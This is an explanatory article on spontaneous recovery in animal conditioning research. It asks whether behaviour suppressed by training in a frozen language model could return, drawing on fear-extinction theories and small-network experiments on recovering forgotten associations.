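# Spontaneous recovery and what could stand in for elapsed time in AI models

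## Spontaneous recovery and the problem of time in a frozen model

Spontaneous recovery is the return of a learned response that had faded, after a delay without further training. The term comes from the study of conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue, such as a sound, because an outcome, such as food or a shock, regularly follows it. Psychologists call this first phase acquisition. In the next phase, extinction, the cue keeps appearing without the outcome, and the response weakens and eventually stops. The delay between the end of extinction and the test is the retention interval. In many experiments, the response is stronger at the end of this interval than at the beginning, although the animal has met neither the cue nor the outcome in between.

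A similar question arises for AI models, because developers routinely train unwanted behaviour out of them and need to know whether it stays out. But a neural network stored on a disk does not change with time, so anyone who expects the behaviour to return has to identify a cause other than elapsed time.

### Pavlov's dog and Quirk's rats

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) described a demonstration he gave during a lecture. His dog had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome because food usually followed. Pavlov ran the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without giving food, and counted the drops of saliva. By the last trial, the dog took 13 seconds to begin salivating and produced 3 drops. Pavlov went on with his lecture, and when he started the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog began salivating after 5 seconds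 and produced 6 drops.

Pavlov's demonstration used a single dog and a reflex he had weakened but not abolished. From his laboratory's wider work, he reported that well-established reflexes always regained their full strength eventually, after a few minutes to several hours, depending mostly on how deep the extinction had been. He concluded that extinction cannot have destroyed the original connection, because a destroyed connection would not grow back by itself, and this conclusion has shaped the field ever since. He also ruled out tired glands as the cause of extinction, since a dog keeps salivating at full strength as long as food keeps following the cue.

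Seventy-five years later, Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, tracked the return of extinguished fear over two weeks in a controlled experiment. Rats first received seven trials that paired a tone with a shock to the feet. A rat that expects a shock freezes, so the share of time it spends motionless is used to measure its fear. One hour later, the rats heard the tone 20 times with no shock, and the freezing died away. Quirk then tested separate groups after 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days. Each delay needed its own group because every test is itself a tone without a shock, so testing the same rats daily would have added a little more extinction each day.

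Quirk found that freezing rose with the length of the delay. If 100 percent is a complete return to the original level, recovery was significantly below 100 percent at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 days, but not significantly different from it at 10 and 14 days.

Quirk also tested for incubation, in which fear of the tone grows with time whether or not extinction has taken place. The test used rats that had received the shocks but no extinction, and it indicated that incubation was not the cause. The rise in freezing in the other rats therefore had to do with extinction losing its effect. When Quirk repeated the tone-alone trials with rats whose freezing had come back completely, the freezing disappeared faster than it had the first time, so some record of extinction was still there after its effect on behaviour had gone.

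Brain damage can leave an animal able to learn extinction but unable to retain it. Lebron (2004) notes that freezing normally stays low for several days after extinction and returns only with sufficient time. Lebron also recounts an earlier experiment on rats with damage to the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Their freezing faded normally within a session, but the next day they could not recall the extinction.

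The regularity of spontaneous recovery is less certain than Pavlov's "invariably" suggests. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* describes rats tested 7, 14, 21 and 28 days after a first check on the extinguished fear, and extinction again suppressed the fear only temporarily. Results in humans are less consistent. One experiment in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* found substantially more fear one week after extinction than on the same day, while others found no reliable return after 48 hours. In *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, volunteers again rated the cue as frightening, expected the unpleasant outcome and startled more strongly, but these responses were no greater in those who waited two weeks than in those who waited one day.

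That last result meets the definition of spontaneous recovery, but it is weaker evidence that the delay itself causes the response to return. Anything that happened between the session and the following day could explain a single jump. A response that climbs step by step over ten days, as in Quirk's rats, links the return much more closely to the length of the interval.

### Three other ways back

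Delay is only one of the things that bring an extinguished response back, and the others are easy to mistake for it.

Renewal is the return of the response when the surroundings differ from those of extinction. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, rats learned to fear a tone in one chamber, went through four extinction sessions in another, and froze at the tone again when returned to the first. Experimenters make chambers distinct by changing the floor bars, the walls or the smell. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) write in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* that renewal can also occur in a new chamber, although it tends to be weak when acquisition and extinction shared a chamber. Psychologists call these surroundings the "context", a word that has a different technical meaning for language models.

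Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal receives the outcome without the cue. A rat that has stopped fearing a tone fears it again after one shock given without the tone. Pavlov had already noticed a similar effect in dogs. He could speed up the return of an extinguished reflex by giving the dog the original food or acid by itself, and after a shallow extinction a single dose was often enough.

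Reacquisition is plain relearning, because the original training starts again. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* describes five experiments on rats that had lost their fear of a chamber and regained it rapidly once the shocks resumed. Relearning was slow in other experiments.

In each of these cases the experimenter moves the animal, shocks it, or trains it again between extinction and test. These interventions have rough counterparts in a model, since a user can change the setting of a request, show the model an example of the old behaviour, or train it on many such examples. Spontaneous recovery is harder to carry over to a model because the experimenter only waits, and waiting has no obvious counterpart.

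### What a language model consists of

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this process until the reply is complete.

The model calculates the next token from two things, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. The context is all the text the model has as input: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results that software has added, and the reply so far.

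Training sets a network's weights. Each step compares the network's predictions with an example, or scores its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant in shorter stages. Developers show the model good answers, reward the replies that human or automatic judges prefer, and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A developer may do it as part of post-training, and a customer may do it later, for instance to adapt the model to legal work.

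Most suppression of unwanted behaviour happens in post-training, and it is seldom extinction in the strict sense. Pavlov extinguished a response by withholding the food until the response faded. A developer who trains a model to refuse a request instead pairs the old cue with a new response, which is closer to what psychologists call counterconditioning. The parallel with animals is therefore loose, but in both cases a response is learned first, a later stage of training suppresses it, and the question is whether it stays suppressed.

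### Why waiting changes nothing

Once training stops, a model's weights no longer change, and the model is called frozen. Most people who use an AI system use a frozen model. It can answer millions of questions without its weights changing, because answering and training are separate operations.

Write w for the weights, c for the context and y for a possible reply. The probability of the reply is then

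p(y | c, w),

where the reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from w, from c and from the tokens before it. The expression has no term for time. Suppose a tester gives the model a certain context on Monday, leaves the computer off for a year, and then gives it exactly the same context again. Neither w nor c has changed, so every possible reply has the same probability as before. The two replies may well differ in wording, since the program draws tokens at random, but the odds behind the draw are identical.

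The argument assumes that the tester also keeps the settings of the random draw fixed, such as the "temperature", which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. Because computers round numbers, the same calculation can still give slightly different results depending on the hardware and on how many requests it is handling at once. These differences can change which of two tokens is picked when the choice is close, but they give no reason to expect a drift towards old behaviour over time.

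A rat waiting ten days for its test eats, sleeps and keeps learning, and its brain changes throughout. Psychologists disagree about which of these changes weakens the effect of extinction. A frozen model undergoes no such changes between tests. If a suppressed behaviour becomes more likely from one test to the next, either the weights or the context has changed.

A model's weights change only through further training or direct editing. Its context changes far more easily, and some of those changes resemble the passage of time. A conversation grows longer with every exchange. Some assistants save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so a question asked in June comes with text that was absent in March. Many systems put today's date in the standing instructions, and a model that can search the web will find different pages next month. These changes can alter a model's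 replies without altering its weights, but time affects the replies only through the text. If a tester deletes the notes, restores the old date and supplies the old search results, the old probabilities return.

Hosted models, which run on a company's computers, add a complication because the provider can put new weights behind a product name without telling anyone. A user who sees an old fault return after three months may therefore be comparing two different models, whose differences come from retraining rather than elapsed time. Similarly, a rat that someone had secretly trained during the delay would be no evidence for spontaneous recovery. The provider may also have rewritten the standing instructions, which is a change of context. To study the question, a researcher needs a copy of the weights, or a version that the provider guarantees not to change, and a record of the full context.

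### A rare fault that seems to come back

Even with weights and context under control, a fault can seem to return when nothing has changed. Suppose that training has made a fault rare without abolishing it, and that it now appears with probability 0.001 each time someone uses the model, independently of all the other uses. The probability of at least one appearance in 1,000 uses is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

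If a fault still occurs with probability 0.001 on each use after training, a developer who runs 100 checks will see no sign of it about 90 percent of the time, and may reasonably believe that it has gone. Once the model is released to the public, the chance that somebody has met the fault is about 63 percent after 1,000 uses, and the expected number of cases after a million uses is 1,000. To the developer this looks just like a response that disappeared and came back after a delay, but the probability of the fault has stayed the same and only the number of uses has grown.

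Spontaneous recovery would mean that the probability of the fault per use had gone up. To check this, a tester has to run the same prompts the same number of times at both points and compare the rates. The early test must also be large enough to catch a rare fault. If the true rate is 0.001, 3,000 checks will miss it about 5 percent of the time. Quirk's design avoids this problem because it compares how much the rats froze at each delay, rather than relying on when a rat first froze, which would have told him very little.

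### Candidates for the role of time

Recovery is only meaningful in a model if something can stand in for time, which means a quantity that grows between suppression and test and has the effect that delay has in an animal. One candidate is further training on material unrelated to the suppressed behaviour, with the retention interval measured in training steps. Another is the loss of the most recent training stage. If later changes to the weights undo the newest learning first, the suppression would wear away and leave the older learning in place. A third candidate is intervening text, which requires no training. The interval would then be the number of tokens between a cue and the instructions or examples that suppressed the response. The last is a long conversation or agent session, where a model works through a task over many steps and may gradually depart from the character its developers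 intended.

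## Why an extinguished response returns after a delay

Whether any of these candidates can stand in for elapsed time depends on what a delay does in an animal. Most psychologists share Pavlov's view that extinction leaves at least part of the original learning in place. They disagree about what happens to the learning from extinction during the delay. It may fade, or it may stay in memory but become harder to retrieve. The animal may also remember extinction well but become less sure that it still applies. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* covers 242 studies and still describes the mechanism as less clear than the ones behind renewal and reinstatement.

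### Time as a change of surroundings

The psychologist Mark Bouton regards spontaneous recovery as a form of renewal. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006), in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, compare an extinguished tone to an ambiguous word. The tone now has two meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and the surroundings determine which one the animal retrieves. "No shock" depends more on the surroundings than "shock" does, which would explain renewal. Bouton adds that surroundings change over time, even if the chamber stays the same. A rat that returns after ten days has left what he calls the temporal context of extinction, and the older meaning, "shock", comes back.

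Surroundings in this sense include the state of the animal's body. Bouton and colleagues describe rats whose fear was extinguished while they were on a tranquilliser and returned when they were off it. A delay could therefore bring a response back through many small changes inside and outside the animal.

If a delay and a change of place work in the same way, the two together should bring back more of the response than either does alone. Tamai and Nakajima (2015), in *Return of Fear in Rats Due to Context Change, Delay of Testing, and Their Combination*, checked this with 48 rats. All of them learned to fear a tone in one setting. Half then went through extinction in the same setting and half in a different one, and every rat took the final test in the original setting, either one day or seven days after extinction. The measure of fear was how far the tone interrupted a thirsty rat's drinking.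 A score of 0.50 means no interruption, and a score of 0 means that the rat stopped drinking altogether. The average scores for the first tone of the test were:

| | Test after 1 day | Test after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the test setting | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Extinction in a different setting | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Either change brought fear back, and the rats that had both were the most afraid. Over the whole test session, the two effects added up. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern in rats that learned to avoid a taste and in people who judged causes and effects. Tamai and Nakajima concede that two independent mechanisms could also add up this way. They prefer a single mechanism because it is simpler, and because several treatments that weaken renewal also weaken spontaneous recovery.

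Reminders of extinction are one such treatment. In experiments that Bouton and colleagues review, a brief visual signal appeared between extinction trials. Showing the signal again just before the delayed test reduced how much of the response returned, and a similar signal also reduced renewal. This suggests that the animals still had the memory of extinction after the delay and needed help to retrieve it. However, the animals may also have learned to treat the signal itself as a sign of safety, so the result does not rule out some fading of the extinction memory.

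The evidence from trial spacing is odder. When rats heard the tone every 4 minutes during extinction, the response recovered after a 16-minute pause. When they had heard it every 16 minutes, the same pause produced no recovery, as if the rats had learned the interval as part of the surroundings. But the response also failed to recover when rats went from 16-minute spacing to a 4-minute pause, although the mismatch was just as large. Bouton and colleagues call this an anomaly. It also points to a general weakness of the account, which is that experimenters can list the differences between two chambers but usually have to infer a change of temporal context from the recovery that the change is supposed to explain.

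### Extinction that fades faster than the original learning

Pavlov thought that extinction builds up a kind of inhibition, which then wears off by itself. The modern form of this idea is that both kinds of learning may fade, but extinction fades faster. An illustrative calculation shows why the difference in speed matters. Let t be the number of days since the end of extinction, and suppose that

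response = exp(−t/100) − 0.9 exp(−t/10).

The first term stands for the original learning and the second for the suppression that extinction added. These numbers do not come from any experiment.

| Days since extinction | Original learning | Suppression | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The response grows sevenfold in a month although the original learning never gets stronger. It peaks around day 24 and then declines, because by then little suppression is left and the original learning is fading too.

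The response rises only if the suppression loses strength faster than the original learning does. At the start of this example, the suppression loses 0.09 a day and the original learning loses 0.01. If both faded at the same rate, the response would start at 0.10 and shrink. In a frozen model, both fading rates are zero, so the response stays at 0.10 however long anyone waits. On this account, a stand-in for time has to weaken the suppression faster than the behaviour it suppresses. Whether further training does this in a language model is an empirical question.

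Paskewitz and colleagues built a stricter version into the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard mathematical account of conditioning in which an animal learns from the difference between the outcome it expected and the one it got. When the shocks stop, the surprise weakens the link between tone and shock, but it also gives the chamber a negative weight, which makes the chamber a signal of safety. Once that negative weight cancels the tone's remaining positive weight, the animal expects no shock and gets none, so it stops learning while part of its fear of the tone remains.

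During the delay, only the negative weights decay. In the illustrative formula, the first term stays at 1, so the response climbs to 0.67 after 10 days and 0.96 after 30, then stays high. This curve fits Quirk's rats, whose fear had returned in full by days 10 and 14, but his experiment ended there and so does not rule out a later decline.

Paskewitz and colleagues cite an older experiment as evidence for the one-sided decay. Animals learned that one cue signalled a shock and another signalled its absence. After 35 days, they feared the danger cue as much as other animals did after one day, but the safety cue calmed them less.

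The same paper acknowledges a result that is difficult to explain this way. If an experimenter extinguishes two responses in the same animal at different times and then tests them together, the one extinguished earlier recovers more. A chamber that has lost its safety should affect both equally. Explaining the difference would require extinction to also produce some inhibition tied to each cue.

Their model makes a prediction that could help distinguish it from Bouton's account. If a delay works by weakening the safety of the extinction chamber, it should matter less when the test takes place somewhere else, where that safety is missing anyway. Paskewitz and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested this, but Tamai and Nakajima's four groups provide something close to the needed comparison. On the first tone, the longer delay lowered the score by 0.27 when the setting stayed the same and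 by only 0.10 when it changed, which is in the predicted direction. However, rats that already score 0.13 have little room to become more afraid, and the difference was not significant over the whole session.

*A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) combines the two accounts in a computer model of the brain's fear circuits. In the model, links from the cue form quickly and last, while links from the surroundings form slowly and decay between trials. Extinction acts only through the surroundings, so its effect is immediately absent in a new place and fades gradually in the old one.

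Their model also predicts that the effects of counterconditioning, which pairs the feared cue with a reward, will last longer than those of extinction, because the reward creates a lasting link to the cue itself. This prediction comes from simulation and has not yet been tested in an experiment. If it is correct, refusal training, which resembles counterconditioning more than it resembles extinction, might be less prone to recovery than the extinction results suggest.

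### Latent causes

Latent-cause inference explains recovery without assuming that the extinction memory is lost. On this account, an animal attributes what happens to hidden states of the world, or latent causes, such as one in which tones come with shocks and another in which they are harmless. When the shocks stop abruptly, the animal infers that a new cause has taken over and learns about it without changing what it knows about the dangerous one. At each later tone, it has to guess which cause is active.

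Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, give a formula for this guess. Before the tone sounds, each possible cause has a weight:

weight of an old cause = Σ exp(−k × age of trial) + b

weight of a new cause = α

The sum runs over all the earlier trials that the animal attributes to the old cause. A cause with many trials gets a high weight, but each trial counts for less as it ages, at a rate set by k. The constant b keeps every old cause possible however long ago it was last active, and α allows for a new cause. Dividing each weight by the total turns it into a probability. Statisticians call this a distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, after diners who tend to join the fuller tables but sometimes start a new one.

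In the experiment that Song and colleagues model, rats heard a tone paired with a shock three times and, a day later, heard the tone alone 24 times. The published settings are k = 0.1, b = 0.1 and α = 0.2. If the age of a trial is measured in hours, then one day after extinction the safe cause has a probability of about 88 percent and the dangerous cause about 5 percent. After another 30 days, the old trials have almost no influence and only b remains for each old cause, so each has a probability of 25 percent and a new cause has the other 50 percent. The tone itself then changes these probabilities, but the dangerous cause starts out about five times as probable as it was a month earlier.

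The rats behaved accordingly. A day after extinction they showed no significant return of fear, but 30 days later they froze significantly more than at the end of extinction. When Song and colleagues set k to zero, so that a trial's age no longer mattered, their simulated animals reacted the same way at both tests and showed no recovery.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Song and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match the results. The model also reproduces only the order of the experimental groups, not the amount of fear in each. Gradual extinction is a fairer test of the theory. If shocks gradually become rarer or weaker, the animal experiences no abrupt change, so it should revise what it knows about the old cause instead of inferring a new one. Little fear should then return.

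In the same experiment, two other groups of rats received five shocks each during the first 15 tones of extinction. For one group the shocks became rarer, and for the other they became more frequent towards the end. Less fear returned in the group whose shocks became rarer.

In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), Kennedy, Lee and colleagues weakened the shocks instead, from 0.8 milliamperes during learning to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days. Two weeks after extinction, these rats froze less than rats whose shocks had stopped at once. Each group had only eight rats, and in a second experiment the difference in spontaneous recovery was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

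The benefit of gradual extinction is not decisive evidence for latent causes. The original latent-cause model could not explain why the order of the shocks mattered, so Song and colleagues had to add assumptions to it. Paskewitz and colleagues reproduce the benefit without latent causes by assuming that occasional shocks keep the animal's attention on the tone and away from the chamber.

### How soon extinction follows learning

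The accounts also differ on how the gap between learning and extinction affects recovery, and the experiments conflict. Robert Rescorla reported in 2004 that spontaneous recovery is greater when extinction follows training sooner. In his first experiment, 16 rats learned over eight days that one signal, either a noise or a light, meant food. Over the next eight days they learned the same about the other signal. Both signals then went through extinction in a single session, about nine days after training ended for the first signal and one day after it ended for the second. The rats responded equally to both throughout extinction. Two days later, and again five days after that, they responded more to the more recently trained signal. Rescorla found the same pattern when rats pressed levers or pulled chains for food, and when pigeons pecked at coloured bars.

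If recovery is due only to the fading of extinction, this gap should make no difference, because the fading starts when extinction ends. The result makes more sense if an animal compares the age of its two experiences. Suppose that it weights each experience by one divided by its age. With a gap of G days between learning and extinction, and T days between extinction and the test, the original training has a share of

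T / (2T + G)

in the animal's expectation. The share grows with the delay before the test and shrinks with the gap before extinction. For Rescorla's first test, with T = 2, it comes to 0.40 for the recently trained signal and 0.15 for the older one. A latent-cause model can produce the same effect, provided that k is small enough for training from a week ago still to count.

Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006), in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, found what looks like the opposite. Rats that went through extinction between 10 minutes and an hour after learning to fear a cue showed little or no spontaneous recovery, while rats that waited 24 to 72 hours showed moderate to strong recovery. Renewal and reinstatement followed the same pattern.

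A newly strengthened connection between nerve cells is easy to weaken at first and becomes resistant later. Myers and colleagues reasoned from this that prompt extinction might erase the fear, while later extinction merely suppresses it. A commentary, *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, adds that drugs which block certain calcium channels prevent extinction if it starts an hour or more after learning, but have no effect if it starts immediately. Song and colleagues propose that when extinction follows within the hour, the animal attributes it to the same latent cause as the shocks and revises what it has learned about that cause.

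Rescorla's and Myers's findings do not directly contradict each other. Rescorla's shortest gap was about a day, the point at which Myers's group began to find strong recovery. Recovery could increase as the gap grows from minutes to a day and decrease as it grows to a week or more.

Findings about extinction in the first few hours after learning are harder to reconcile. In *Early extinction after fear conditioning*, rats that went through extinction 15 minutes after learning lost their fear only briefly, and extinction had little lasting effect even when it started up to six hours after learning. Powell, Escobar and Kimble (2013), in *Delaying interference training has equivalent effects in various Pavlovian interference paradigms*, also found more recovery after immediate than after delayed extinction, and the same pattern in two other procedures where new learning conflicts with old. We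 therefore can't assume that suppressing a response promptly erases it. A long gap doesn't make extinction permanent either. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, rats regained their fear in the original chamber even when four weeks had passed between learning and extinction.

### Five tests for a stand-in for time

The three accounts differ on the mechanism, but they imply much the same evidence for recovery. In an AI model, a quantity that grows between suppression and test can reasonably be compared to elapsed time if the following five conditions hold.

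1. The model learned the response, and a check immediately after suppression shows that the response has gone or become rare. All three accounts require this, because each traces recovery to original learning that extinction left in place. Using the same prompts at both checks also helps to rule out renewal.

2. The interval contains neither the original training nor its outcome. This follows from the definition of spontaneous recovery, which excludes reacquisition and reinstatement. Latent-cause inference shows why even a single exception matters, since one shock is strong evidence that the dangerous cause is active again. For an AI model, the intervening material must contain no examples of the old behaviour and no reward for it. Bouton's account makes the boundary with renewal less sharp, because the interval itself changes the surroundings. The tester can at least keep the final prompt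 fixed and let only the interval grow.

3. The return exceeds anything seen in a control that never learned the response. All three accounts imply this too, since without the original learning there is nothing to recover. Bouton and colleagues describe a control of this kind in rats. A visit to a chamber where the rats had received shocks revived their fear of an extinguished tone, but it did not make them afraid of a tone that had never signalled a shock. The equivalent for an AI model is a copy that never learned the behaviour and goes through the same interval. If both copies begin to misbehave equally, the interval has created the fault and not revived it.

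4. The return grows with the interval. This follows most directly from the fading account, but Bouton's gradual change of surroundings and the levelling of probabilities among latent causes also imply it. None of them requires growth without end. The response declines again in the two-rate example, and in the latent-cause model it levels off. Animals can also depart from the rule at short delays. In *Temporal dynamics of recovery from extinction shortly after extinction acquisition*, rats showed more fear one hour and four hours after extinction than at later tests on the same day and the next. In people, the systematic review suggests that a delay of about 24 hours may produce the strongest recovery. A tester therefore needs several intervals, and should keep the gap between the original training and the suppression constant.

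5. A brief reminder or a little retraining suppresses the response again. This follows from the two accounts in which the memory of extinction survives. Bouton's account predicts it because a reminder helps the animal to retrieve that memory. In the latent-cause model, one harmless tone can be enough to make the safe cause the likelier one, and Song and colleagues had to add a tendency to repeat recent behaviour because real rats calmed down more slowly. The fading account predicts easy suppression only while some of the old suppression is left. In the two-rate example, more than a third of it remains after 10 days and almost none after 100, by which time retraining should take as long as it did originally. An AI model that meets the other four conditions but needs the full amount of retraining has probably lost its suppression, whereas one that responds to a short reminder still has it.

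## How unrelated training revives lost associations in small networks

Of the possible stand-ins for elapsed time, further training has the longest history. Since the 1980s, researchers have taught small neural networks a set of associations, disturbed what the networks had learned, and found that training on other material brought some of it back. Most of these networks have at most a few thousand weights, so it is possible to work out why this happens. The explanation differs between experiments where the other material was new to the network and those where it was part of what the network had originally learned.

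### Relearning part of a forgotten set

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 associations. Each paired two random strings of ten zeros and ones, so knowing one pair didn't help in guessing another. The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. After 1,300 passes through the set, it knew every pair. Hinton and Plaut then trained it for 400 passes on 5 new pairs, which damaged its recall of the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100.

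The pairs that Hinton and Plaut left out of the retraining also improved. Early on, these pairs improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when the retraining covered only 10 of the 100.

This happens because the network spreads each association over many weights. Retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values, which were also right for the other pairs. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network without hidden units, whose weights had picked up random noise. In that network, correcting one pair improves any other pair by, on average, a quarter as much. If a pair gains 1 unit from its own correction, retraining 50 pairs gives each pair left out 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units and each retrained pair 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units. The pairs left out therefore initially improve 94 percent as fast as the retrained ones. With 10 retrained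 pairs, the figure is 77 percent. The benefit shrinks as retraining goes on.

Improvement on items outside the retraining set could also come from ordinary generalization, which would help even a network that had never learned those items. Atkins and Murre distinguished recovery from generalization in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998). In networks with hidden units, they found recovery without any generalization, and recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their original values.

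However, retraining on 10 of the original pairs repeats part of acquisition, so it can't stand in for a delay. The fast weights in Hinton and Plaut's network come closer. Each connection had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that shrank by 1 percent after every update. What the network learned only in its fast weights faded by itself and uncovered what the slow weights held, much like the process proposed in the fading account of extinction. Ordinary language models have no such fast weights.

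### Training on something new

Harvey and Stone (1996) went further in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, claiming that a network's memory of an old task usually improves when it starts learning an unrelated one. They called this effect spontaneous recovery. The title comes from their fanciful example of a student who has forgotten some French and prepares for an exam by practising on a unicycle. In their experiment, a network first learns task A. Then either random noise or training on a task B disturbs its weights. Finally, the network trains on a new task C while the experimenter keeps testing it on A.

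Their explanation is geometric. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves the network through this space. Let A be the point where the network performs task A perfectly, and suppose that its performance on task A gets worse with distance from that point. The disturbance moves the weights to a point B on a sphere of radius r around A. The network performs task A better at every point inside the sphere than at B. Training on task C then moves the weights in a straight line from B towards a point C, at distance d from A. If this line enters the sphere, performance on task A improves at first.

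When C lies outside the sphere, the line fails to enter it only if B is on the part of the surface that faces C. This part is a cap whose edge consists of the points where lines from C just touch the sphere. Let θ be the angle at A between the direction of C and the edge of the cap, so that cos θ = r/d. If B is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere, the probability of failure is the cap's share of the surface. In n dimensions, this share is

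R(n, θ) = ∫₀^θ sin^(n−2) φ dφ / ∫₀^π sin^(n−2) φ dφ.

Suppose that C is 1.41 times as far from A as B is, which makes θ 45 degrees, or π/4. The formula then gives:

| Number of weights | R(n, π/4) | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | θ/π | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1 − cos θ)/2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | (θ − sin θ cos θ)/π | 0.09 |
| 10 | from the integrals | 0.007 |

The probability falls because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The directions from A to B and from A to C are therefore nearly perpendicular, and B is hardly ever on the cap. For any fixed ratio of d to r, the probability of failure approaches zero as the number of weights grows.

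The same right angle keeps the improvement small. By Pythagoras, the line from B to C comes no closer to A than rd/√(r² + d²). With d = 1.41r, the closest distance is 0.82r, which the network reaches a third of the way to C. It is back at distance r two thirds of the way along, and it ends up further from A than it started. With d = 20r, the network gets only about a tenth of a percent closer to A, and it reaches that point after about 1/400 of the path. The network should therefore improve briefly and then decline, with a smaller and briefer improvement the further away the new task lies. Quirk's rats, in contrast, regained more and more of their fear over ten days.

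To test the prediction, Harvey and Stone used a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's and again taught it 100 random pairs (set A). In the first experiment, they disturbed the weights by training on 5 new pairs (set B) for 400 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training examples. They then trained on another 5 new pairs (set C) for 50 epochs. They chose B and C from 20 sets of five pairs, which gave 380 combinations. After the first epoch on C, performance on A had improved in 241 of the 380 runs, or 63 percent. After the fifth epoch, fewer than half of the runs still performed better on A than before training on C.

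The second experiment replaced training on B with a random change of about the same length. This time 248 of the 380 runs (65 percent) had improved after one epoch, and a majority stayed better for all 50 epochs. The published counts show how many runs improved but not by how much. The runs share the same task A and the same 20 small sets, so they provide weaker evidence than 380 independent networks would.

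The effect is much weaker than the geometry predicts. This network has about 2,000 connections, and with that many dimensions the formula gives a success rate of almost 99 percent even if C is 20 times as far from A as B is. Harvey and Stone attribute the difference to their simplified assumptions. Real training follows an irregular path instead of a straight line. Many settings of the weights work equally well for task C, and training may head for the nearest one, so its position depends on where the network started. The disturbance may also be confined to fewer dimensions than there are weights, and training on B may push the weights in some directions more than others.

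That last assumption can't explain most of the gap, because the random change in the second experiment satisfied it and the success rate after one epoch was almost the same. The assumption may have more to do with how long the improvement lasts. Developers suppress behaviour in AI models by training, not by adding noise, so the first experiment is the better guide. In that experiment, the effect was gone within a few epochs.

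The distance a network's weights have moved is also an imperfect measure of what the network has lost. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a random change can move the weights far without selectively removing the knowledge in question.

Geoffrey Hinton suggested a different explanation to Harvey and Stone. Training on C might make the network's outputs less extreme, which lowers squared error on average. This would improve the score on A even in a network that had never learned A, so it would not be recovery. Harvey and Stone did not run a control with such a network.

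### Facts that return while the network learns others

In a more recent experiment, lost associations partly returned late in the new training, when the sphere argument predicts a decline. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a two-layer network two sets of facts, A and B, with the answers for each set drawn from a different half of a vocabulary. They then trained the network only on new facts, whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned while this training continued, and then slowly eroded.

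The network turns each question into a list of internal numbers, rescales the list to a fixed overall size, and reads the answer from the result. Because all the questions have something in common, early training on the new facts pushes the numbers for every fact, old and new, in the same direction. This push favours B's half of the vocabulary and hides the answers to A, but it leaves the differences between the facts in A almost intact. Once the network begins to learn the new facts individually, the push interferes with this learning, because in a list of fixed size a large common part leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Training therefore reduces the push, and the answers to A reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to the numbers for each old fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting loss.

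Palit and colleagues tested this by removing one part of the setup at a time. Without the rescaling step, A collapsed and never recovered. When the new answers came from both halves of the vocabulary, A declined gradually, with no collapse to recover from. The researchers expect the recovery to be weaker on real data than in this deliberately extreme network. However, they also found it in a small transformer and, for some kinds of new facts, in a language model with about a billion weights.

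The same training first hides the old facts and then restores them, so the experiment has no separate suppression stage. The result would look much like spontaneous recovery to a tester who started measuring when accuracy on the old facts was lowest, because those facts return gradually during training that never mentions them. But their return depends on the network learning the new facts, not on the number of training steps itself. When Palit and colleagues varied the transformer's learning rate and batch size, the number of steps needed to reach the turning point changed by up to a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same.

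### Why the kind of forgetting matters

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved that when a network relearns some of the associations it has forgotten, as in Hinton and Plaut's case, the rest should usually improve too. The proof applies to networks that have at least as many weights as associations and are linear, meaning that their output is a weighted sum of their inputs. It assumes that the forgetting comes from random noise added to the weights, equally likely in every direction.

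In a network with two weights and two associations, relearning one association improves the other with probability 0.68. The probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if the numbers of relearned and remaining associations grow in proportion.

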